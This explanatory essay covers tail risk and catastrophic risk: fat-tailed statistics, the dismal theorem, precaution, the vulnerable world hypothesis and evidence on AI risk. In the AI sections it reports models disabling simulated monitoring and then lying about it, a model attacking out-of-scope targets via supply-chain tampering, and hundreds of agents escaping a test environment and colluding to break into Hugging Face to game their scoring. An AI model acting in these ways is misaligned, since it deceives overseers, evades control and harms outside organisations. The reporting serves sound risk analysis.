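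Whether epidemics follow a power law is disputed. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution, whose average is always finite, could explain them equally well. The power law held up against the log-normal only for the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths, and the estimate of *a* depended on the cut-off.

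Corral's fitted values imply that the average epidemic kills about 14 million people, nearly 200 times the median, even if no toll can exceed the world's population. Statisticians disagree about whether to call a log-normal tail "fat", but this matters less for policy than it seems to, because a few extreme epidemics cause most of the expected deaths whichever term they use.

### Learning from a short history

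When tails are fat, a short record usually understates the risk. Suppose a disaster that kills ten million people has a 1% chance of happening each year, so the true average is 100,000 deaths a year. A 20-year record has an 82% chance of containing no such disaster, and therefore an average of zero deaths. If it contains one, the average is 500,000 deaths a year, five times too high.

The same problem affects the debate over whether war is in decline. Cirillo and Taleb found that conflicts with at least 5 million casualties began 93 years apart on average. If such wars occur at random at that rate, there is a 52% chance of going sixty years without one, even if the danger has not changed. The quiet decades after the Second World War are therefore weak evidence of lasting peace, though they are not evidence against it. The average gap also depends on how one counts casualties, and it fell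 to 35 years when Cirillo and Taleb rescaled them to today's population, which makes ancient wars larger.

Economists made a similar mistake before 2008. They called the period since the 1980s the "great moderation" because financial data had been so stable. Taleb and colleagues point out that financial firms were meanwhile becoming more dependent on each other, which the data did not show.

Small risks also add up over the years, as ten developers' small chances of a mistake did in the unilateralist's curse. If the years are independent, a risk of 0.2% a year comes to 1 − 0.998^50, or about 9.5%, over fifty years, and to 63% over 500. Taleb and colleagues conclude that anyone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery, will eventually be ruined. That is true if the yearly risk stays the same. If people halve it after every fifty years, the total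 risk levels off at about 18%.

### The dismal theorem

Governments often use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on safety. This method multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that the method can fail when tails are fat, a result he called the "dismal theorem".

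The argument starts with how much people value a little more consumption, meaning the goods and services they use. An extra loaf of bread is worth far more to a starving person than to a rich one. Weitzman usually assumes that an extra unit of consumption becomes 100 times as valuable if consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, and 10,000 times as valuable if it falls to a hundredth.

He then shows why the tail is likely to be fat. Even if future consumption follows a thin-tailed bell curve, people have to estimate the curve's width from a limited number of observations, none of which is likely to come from an extreme disaster. Allowing for the chance that the curve is wider than it looks makes the tail fat.

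The probabilities in this table are made up. Each worse disaster is less likely, but the probability falls more slowly than the value of an extra unit rises.

| Consumption falls to | Probability | Value of an extra unit (today = 1) | Probability × value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/10 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 8,000 | 10,000 | 1.25 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 27,000 | 1 million | 37 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 in 64,000 | 100 million | 1,563 |

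If the table continued forever, the last column would add up to infinity. Society would then give up almost anything today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future.

Weitzman knew that an infinite answer was useless in practice, so he set a floor below which consumption cannot fall and tied it to how much people would pay to avoid death. The floor is 1% of today's consumption if people value a life at 100 times a year's consumption, and 0.1% if they value it at 1,000 times. In the table, lowering the floor from 1% to 0.1% raises the total from 1.35 to about 38. The total is now finite, but it depends mostly on the floor, which nobody can measure.

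The economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, and he developed the criticism in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). One condition is that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus shows that governments would then have to pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a collision, even one in a number with a million zeros, although no society behaves this way.

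The tail also has to be fat enough for the theorem to hold. Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and estimated an a of about 4.2. For the worst collapses, he estimated about 2.4, though this figure is less certain. With an a of 3, the theorem would hold only if the value of an extra unit rose with at least the fourth power of the fall in consumption, instead of the square as in the table. Nordhaus considers that much risk aversion implausible.

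This evidence is less reassuring than it looks. A country in collapse can still trade with its neighbours and receive aid, but the whole world could not. The sample also contains no global catastrophe, so using it to estimate the chance of one has the same problem as relying on the short record.

Nordhaus and Weitzman also disagreed about the likelihood of extreme warming. Weitzman had suggested, as a very rough estimate, a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C. He based this partly on an average of the high-end estimates from 22 studies. Nordhaus objected that combining independent studies properly would make the tail thinner. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman granted that Nordhaus had a valid point in principle, but answered that his argument would still hold even if the chance were 2%. He also noted that Nordhaus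 used the same assumption about the value of consumption in his own models.

Nordhaus's more practical objection is that the theorem contains no policies. If no affordable measure could stop the largest asteroids, the damage they would do is irrelevant to the choice among available measures.

Tails can also matter a great deal without producing infinities. In another of Nordhaus's examples, officials decide how far from a fault line people may build. Planning for the worst earthquake in 100 years might suggest 100 metres. If planning for rarer and rarer earthquakes changes the distance less each time, the officials can settle on an answer. Under the dismal theorem, the distance would keep growing without limit. So the theorem is a good reason to distrust a precise cost-benefit figure that leaves out the worst cases, but not a good reason for unlimited spending.

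### Very small probabilities

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the worst outcomes deserve serious attention even when they are unlikely. A 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people has the same expected toll as the certain death of 8 million. Human extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Societies normally make dangerous technologies safer by learning from accidents, but nobody would survive extinction to learn from it. Since protection against extinction benefits every country, each government has a reason to rely on others to provide it.

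Critics object that such reasoning lets tiny, invented probabilities determine every decision. Philosophers illustrate this with "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if the victim refuses. If the victim gives the threat a one in ten billion chance of being real, the expected loss from refusing is 100 lives, so paying seems worthwhile. If the victim thinks the chance is even lower, the stranger can make up for it by threatening more people.

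Ignoring every probability below some threshold makes sense only if the threshold applies to the total risk from all sources. If 1,000 laboratories each run a 1-in-100,000 risk of starting a deadly pandemic every year, each could call its own risk negligible, but together they create a yearly risk of about 1%.

Asking where a probability comes from is more useful. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact by counting craters and tracking orbits, so even a one-in-a-million figure is informative. The mugger's victim has no evidence and could just as easily invent an equal chance that paying would cause the deaths. Published estimates of the risk from AI are often far too large for this objection to apply, so the dispute over them is mainly about evidence.

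### Precaution

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting before the evidence is complete. A weak version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Taleb and colleagues propose a much stronger version for actions that might cause ruin on a global scale, which would require supporters of such an action to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

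Taleb and colleagues restrict this demand to harm that is both systemic and irreversible. In their view, genetically modified crops qualify because they could spread through connected ecosystems, but a nuclear accident does not because its damage is comparatively limited and well understood. They reject cost-benefit analysis for cases that qualify, since they regard ruin as an infinite harm that no finite benefit could outweigh.

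The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, can risk serious harm, and the principle would then forbid them all. Banning nuclear power, for example, may mean burning more coal, and banning a new crop may leave people hungry.

Taleb and colleagues can answer much of this criticism, since burning more coal in one country is not global ruin. Sunstein also supports special precautions against catastrophes, so the two positions overlap. But his objection still applies when either choice could lead to ruin. Suppose a new biotechnology would cut the yearly risk of a civilisation-ending natural pandemic from 0.2% to 0.1%, but add a 0.02% yearly risk of an engineered one. Calling ruin infinitely bad cannot settle whether to use the technology, because ruin is possible either way. Comparing the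 probabilities can settle it, since the risk over fifty years is about 5.8% with the technology and 9.5% without it.

Near-certainty is also a very demanding standard. Taleb and colleagues apply it whenever harm could plausibly spread worldwide, and critics could have made that case against the internet or air travel. The principle is most convincing when delay does little harm and the action cannot be undone.

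### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether technological progress as a whole could lead to catastrophe. As *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* recounts, he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, while a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball yet, but they keep drawing and cannot put a ball back.

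Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop people from secretly preparing terrible crimes, no authority can make all governments cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that some would cause destruction even if it harmed them greatly. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of Bostrom's paper, sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

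Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Bostrom's name | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Anyone can build an atomic bomb from household materials |
| Safe first strike | Powerful governments gain by using a devastating weapon first | One attack could destroy all of an enemy's missiles |
| Worse global warming | Many people each gain from doing a little harm | Ordinary emissions heat the planet several times faster than they actually do |
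| Surprising strangelets | Inventors cause a disaster by accident | The first atomic test sets fire to the atmosphere, a possibility that its physicists checked beforehand |

These have different causes and need different remedies. Watching individuals could prevent someone from building a bomb at home but would not stop a government from striking first. Bostrom argues that making a vulnerable world safe in general would require much more effective global governance and far stronger preventive policing, possibly including constant surveillance of everyone.

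The hypothesis is hard to test against history. Even if people have made 1,000 major inventions without disaster, the chance that the next one is a black ball could still be about 1 in 330, because at those odds 1,000 safe inventions in a row would happen 5% of the time. The record also could not include an invention that ended civilisation, because nobody would be here to compile it.

The urn analogy is also misleading in one respect, because inventions affect each other. A method for making viruses is less dangerous if the world already has rapid vaccines and good air filters. The order in which technologies arrive therefore matters, and people can influence it by funding defences first.

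Bostrom's remedy could itself cause a catastrophe. A government able to watch everyone could crush all opposition, and a world government that turned tyrannical would have no foreign rivals to bring it down. Whether the protection is worth that danger depends on how likely a black ball is, which nobody knows.

Less drastic controls may be enough for some technologies. Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons largely by guarding uranium and plutonium, without having to watch everyone who has studied physics. This works because these weapons need materials that are scarce and hard to make. The same approach would fail against a weapon that anyone could build from household materials.

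## Evidence on catastrophic risk from AI

AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so researchers cannot estimate the risk by counting past cases, as they can with epidemics. They have to rely on expert opinion, tests of what AI systems can do, and smaller-scale harms that have already occurred.

An example with invented numbers shows how much one incident can raise an estimate of catastrophic risk. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe only by escaping its developer's control, surviving attempts to shut it down, and then gaining the means to kill on a huge scale. If each step has a 10% chance once the previous one has happened, the total risk is 1 in 1,000. If an incident shows that escape is certain to happen, the risk rises to 1 in 100, but that figure still depends on two steps nobody has observed.

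### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered. Each participant received one of three questions about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. One concerned future AI advances in general, one concerned people's inability to control advanced AI, and one was limited to the next 100 years.

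*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered the general version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, and across all three versions only 51% of respondents answered 10% or more. If a few more had answered 5%, the median could have stayed at 5%. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

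About 90% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2024 did not reply, and nobody knows whether they were less worried than those who did. If only 30% of non-respondents would have given an estimate of 10% or more, compared with 51% of respondents, the share among everyone contacted would be 0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 30% = 32%, and the median would be below 10%. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underrate its method, partly because an earlier write-up described it too briefly.

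The answers also depend heavily on wording. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about the automation of every occupation, they put the 50% date at 2098. The 56-year gap between answers to such similar questions is a good reason not to treat the 10% as a precise measurement.

AI researchers' expertise may not help them much in judging catastrophic risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. They may know how to train a model without having thought about how it could escape control or how people could prevent that.

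Self-selected groups often give much higher figures. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was between 40% and 60%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considered absurdly high.

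According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not a representative sample. People who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety. Employees may also know things that outsiders don't, but readers can't tell what those things are from a probability alone.

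Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. This does not necessarily mean that they think the risk is high, since a researcher who put the risk of extinction at only 1% could reasonably take the same position.

### Specialists and superforecasters

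In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 169 specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) estimated threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. The two groups disagreed more about extinction, and most about extinction caused by AI.

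| Group | Outcome | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or a similar loss of human power, with no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | 10% |
| Specialists, 2022 | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 1% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% |

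The AI Impacts figures are higher partly because the survey question is broader. It includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power, while the tournament's extinction question does not.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress. When the institute checked their accuracy, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

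Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. These results therefore do not show that the specialists are more likely to be right about extinction.

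The Olympiad result weakens one reason for a low estimate of the risk, the belief that very capable AI is far away. It provides much less evidence about whether people could control such AI.

Forecasts can also change meaning when people summarise them. The institute asked members of LEAP, its newer expert panel, what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it after criticism.

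Tail risk usually means a severe outcome with a low probability. The superforecasters' 0.38% fits that meaning much better than the AI researchers' median of 10%, for which "tail" would describe only how bad the outcome is.

The period an estimate covers also matters. A 10% chance spread evenly over 100 years is about 0.1% a year, while Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is at least 1% a year. Two people who both say "10%" can therefore differ tenfold on the yearly risk if they mean different periods.

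### Biological weapons

AI models do better than experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge, but this doesn't show that they help beginners in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether they do with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that is not known to cause disease.

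Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. This is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people succeeded in either group. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With as few successes as they saw, a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

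Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. The combined estimate across tasks was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter, or more than doubled it.

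The participants' experience helps explain the gap between written tests and laboratory work. The models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences or materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. Over the trial, people with AI became less confident that it helped, while people without it became more confident that it would have.

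The trial cannot show how likely an attack is. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and they studied beginners instead of trained biologists. They also warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Multiplying the chance of a successful attack by 1.4 could lead to many deaths if that chance is substantial, but an extremely small chance would remain extremely small.

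Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons.

More recent models may be more useful to people who already have skills and money. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. These are Anthropic's judgements of its own product, and there seems to be no comparable public laboratory trial with models from 2026.

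### Cyberattacks

Evidence about cyberattacks is stronger, because researchers can let AI attack a realistic copy of a computer network without harming anyone. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) found 77% of the flaws in real software. Criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in their attacks.

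In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results from simulated tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, The Next Web reported. It did this by tampering with software that other people install, known as a supply-chain attack. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

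Nobody had asked Astra to carry out these attacks, so the results concern what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. But they are not an estimate of how often it would attack real companies, because the safeguards were off and the institute designed the simulation to look for dangerous behaviour.

On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework and a first for one of its models. The 2025 version of the framework reserved this level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

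This label restricts what OpenAI can sell, so the company had a commercial reason to avoid it, which makes the label more believable. However, the label could also serve as advertising for a powerful product. Killing a tenth of humanity would also take far more than breaking into a computer network. An attacker would have to disable hospitals, power grids or other essential services in many countries and keep them from recovering.

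### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The systems would need the ability to resist control, a tendency to use it, and an environment that gave them the opportunity.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, judged that current systems lacked the ability to escape human control. Its evidence, which ran to December 2025, included agents that lost track of long tasks and models that could not pass the identity checks needed to rent computers. It also described early warning signs, including laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. Models had also become better at recognising tests, so a system that behaves well in a test may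 behave differently elsewhere.

Five months later, OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of its AI agents when they left their isolated environment and broke into the software platform Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them so that they could game it.

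OpenAI did not notice the break-in in time to prevent it. According to its technical report, the break-in took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

The incident does not meet the definition of loss of control, because OpenAI stopped the agents without enormous cost. The February judgement concerned earlier systems, so the incident does not prove it wrong, but it does make it a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. Bengio and colleagues had found little evidence on whether agents would collude with each other, and hundreds of agents have since colluded against a real company.

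Some people are reassured that the agents seem to have been pursuing a better score rather than power or survival. Others are worried because such an ordinary goal was enough to start a large attack, and developers routinely give AI systems scores to pursue.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). The incident supports concern about the first step in the example at the start of this section. It gives much weaker support for concern about the later steps, because the agents did not have to survive a determined attempt to shut them down.

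### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against expecting an AI catastrophe. They argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to test AI on minor decisions before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. They accept that an AI system could pretend to be safe, but they regard this as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a system's inner workings and better AI also makes deception easier to detect.

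The Hugging Face attack only partly fits this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the danger to come from the use of AI, not its development, yet these agents attacked a company during a test that was supposed to isolate them. However, OpenAI responded by pausing some training and tightening its controls, much as the paperclip example predicts. Whether such responses are enough depends on whether the first serious failures are small enough to learn from.

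The most detailed reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the least cautious users will determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve an AI tool, but in a study the reply cites, 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI companies can also adopt their own models without waiting for cautious customers or regulators.

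The two sides disagree most about what happens next inside those companies. The AI Futures Project expects AI to start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years, which would leave institutions little time to learn from small failures. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in research to keep growing gradually. Companies can measure how much AI speeds up their work, so evidence on this should be available well before any catastrophe.

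Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk might be zero and that further research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more observations resolved the uncertainty. They do not consider nuclear war speculative in this sense, because more observation would not reveal whether it will happen.

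The distinction is a good argument for research but a poor one for giving the risk a low priority. If the true risk is equally likely to be zero or 20%, the risk for someone deciding today is 10%. Astronomers could safely wait because waiting did not make the asteroid more likely to hit the Earth, but AI developers continue to build more capable systems while researchers study the danger.

The AI Futures Project also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor take other uncertain harms seriously, such as the erosion of social trust, although nobody can calculate their probability either. It compares them to people who dismissed COVID-19 in early March 2020 because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. But one famous case of too little caution is not representative of past warnings, and the reply also mentions the false alarm over Halley's Comet in 1910.

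Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their view of misuse does not depend on slow adoption, unlike their expectation of slow effects on jobs. A criminal can use AI to attack a hospital without first reorganising a business around it. The risk from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new capability.

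Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly hopeful about defenders in cybersecurity. Automated tools have been able to find software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and they became mainly a defensive technology even though anyone could download them. But Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a smooth transition, and they think poorly protected schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They accept that limiting access to the most advanced systems might help for a short time. Since open-weight models are only months behind, they would rather use that time to strengthen defences than rely on keeping dangerous capabilities scarce.

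The AI Futures Project objects that defensive AI systems are useless if they are misaligned too, because they might cooperate with the attackers. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on AI to guard against AI, but less of a problem for physical safeguards. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders and refuse dangerous ones, whether a person or an AI system placed them.

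## How the four kinds of risk interact

A company that makes synthetic DNA can refuse dangerous orders only while its computers work and its staff have time to check them. A wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks could disable the computers and take up the staff's time, so one AI harm would make another more likely. Researchers call a set of crises that worsen each other a polycrisis.

### The polycrisis argument

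The philosopher Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that AI could cause one. He makes three claims:

1. AI will cause several distinct harms. His list includes cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, easier access to weapons, accidents, lower wages or higher unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power.
2. These harms will worsen each other, so that together they do much more damage than they would have done separately.
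3. The combined damage will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

Bales says only that each claim is plausible enough to deserve further study. He notes that when NASA plans a mission, it looks for ways the mission could fail without trying to prove that it will. He also sets aside AI's benefits, such as the possibility that it helps cyber defenders more than attackers.

He starts from a fairly ordinary future, in which no single actor dominates the world, people can keep up with change, and no AI system has unlimited ambitions. Someone who doubts that a superintelligent machine will suddenly seize power could still accept this starting point.

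Most of the support for the second claim comes from the idea that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with all the others. Bales describes four ways this could happen.

Unemployment and inequality could weaken the social contract, the understanding that makes people accept their government. In some historical theories, inequality leads more people to compete for a place in the elite. Those who fail try to overthrow the elite, with support from a resentful public, and the unrest leaves the government less able to act. The nationalist vote in regions that lost their factories may be a mild version of this.

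Responding to harm also uses up money and staff. At the worst points of the COVID-19 pandemic, British hospitals had little capacity to spare. Repeated disasters can wear people down until they stop believing that anything will help.

Rich people could protect themselves from many harms, for instance by using private hospitals, and would then have less reason to use their influence to fix the problem. Disinformation and very rapid change could also leave the public too poorly informed to agree on what the problem is.

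The strain on staff and budgets has the best evidence, because the pandemic made it visible. The arguments about resentment and protected elites partly conflict, since elites who fear a coup have an urgent reason to deal with unemployment. Private hospitals would also be little help to elites if a cyberattack cut off electricity to the whole region.

For the third claim, Bales describes three routes to catastrophe. A small group could gain extreme power while weakened institutions failed to stop it. People could hand over most decisions to AI systems that serve narrow interests or pursue crude targets such as GDP. This second route resembles gradual disempowerment. Or AI systems could seize power, which would be easier if powerful people had already given them a lot of power.

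His assumption that no single actor dominates no longer holds in the first route. He allows this because his assumptions describe only the start of the scenario. But the later steps then need their own evidence, because a modest starting point doesn't make his claims about the ending modest.

### How links change the odds

A link between two crises can make them more likely to happen together. Suppose each has a 10% chance of happening in a given decade. If they are independent, the chance of both is 10% × 10% = 1%. If the first raises the chance of the second to 40%, the chance of both is 10% × 40% = 4%.

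In the table, either crisis alone causes a loss of 10. In the second row, the first crisis helps to cause the second, which has a 10% chance if the first doesn't happen. In the third row, neither crisis causes the other, but the same events tend to produce both, and each still has a 10% chance overall.

| | Neither | Only one | Both | Average loss if both together cost 20 | Average loss if both together cost 50 |
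| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 81% | 18% | 1% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| First helps cause second | 81% | 15% | 4% | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Shared cause | 84% | 12% | 4% | 2.0 | 3.2 |

If two crises do no more damage together than they would separately, a shared cause leaves the average loss at 2.0, because the crises coincide more often but more decades have neither. The average rises only if the crises do extra damage together, as in Bales's second claim, or if one makes the other more likely.

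The kind of link also affects what a government should do. In the second row, preventing the first crisis lowers the chance of the second from 13% to 10%. In the third row, preventing the first doesn't change the chance of the second, because the shared cause remains. Very fast progress in AI, for example, could cause both mass unemployment and the dominance of one AI company, so seeing both in the same decade would not prove that either had led to the other.

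### Sudden and gradual routes to catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive route, a single superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster that reaches almost every part of society. In the accumulative route, many AI systems each do limited damage, which builds up and spreads between sectors. Society gradually loses its ability to absorb shocks, until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse.

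Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

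This story includes displacement, concentration, coordination failure and a tail event. It ends in collapse, whereas gradual disempowerment could leave a working economy that people no longer control. But the story is a thought experiment without probabilities, and its trigger, an attack that blacks out three continents, would be a catastrophe even for a healthy society. The example therefore gives little idea of how much the earlier damage contributed to the collapse.

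Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that became global. The pandemic shows how far a crisis can spread, but it is poor evidence that recovery could become impossible, because most economies recovered.

Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity realistic and wants monitoring to detect when society is close to a critical threshold. Such monitoring would be useful if researchers knew where the thresholds were, a question she leaves to later work.

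### Four links and the evidence for them

The link from job loss to concentrated wealth has the clearest mechanism. When labour's share of income falls, more income goes to the few people who own most of the capital. Bales adds that AI could lower the value of low-paid work while making highly paid people more productive. Job loss would not concentrate wealth in this way if labour's share did not fall, or if taxes or public ownership spread the gains. The main employment studies have not found job losses large enough to have this effect.

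Concentrated power could weaken oversight, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that concentration alone does not show that catastrophe would follow. An argument for catastrophe also has to explain why nobody manages to correct the harm. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) offers part of an explanation. If all Western work on AGI moved into one project, fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose malpractice, and the project would be less independent of the US government. The project could promise checks and balances, but it could break that promise more easily than it could escape competition.

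This argument is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for it from AI. Anthropic and OpenAI were competing with each other when they tried to limit what outside evaluators could publish, so market concentration does not explain that attempt.

The race models explain why competition might lead companies to neglect safety, and there are a few real cases. In one, which involved a brake that Uber had disabled, competition contributed to a death. Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 paper on cooperation between developers, argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that rapid AGI development is already driving companies to cut corners, and he warns of catastrophic accidents, misuse or war.

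But competition can also improve safety. Forethought points out that developers have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so although there is good evidence that competition can reduce care, the evidence that it does so overall is much weaker.

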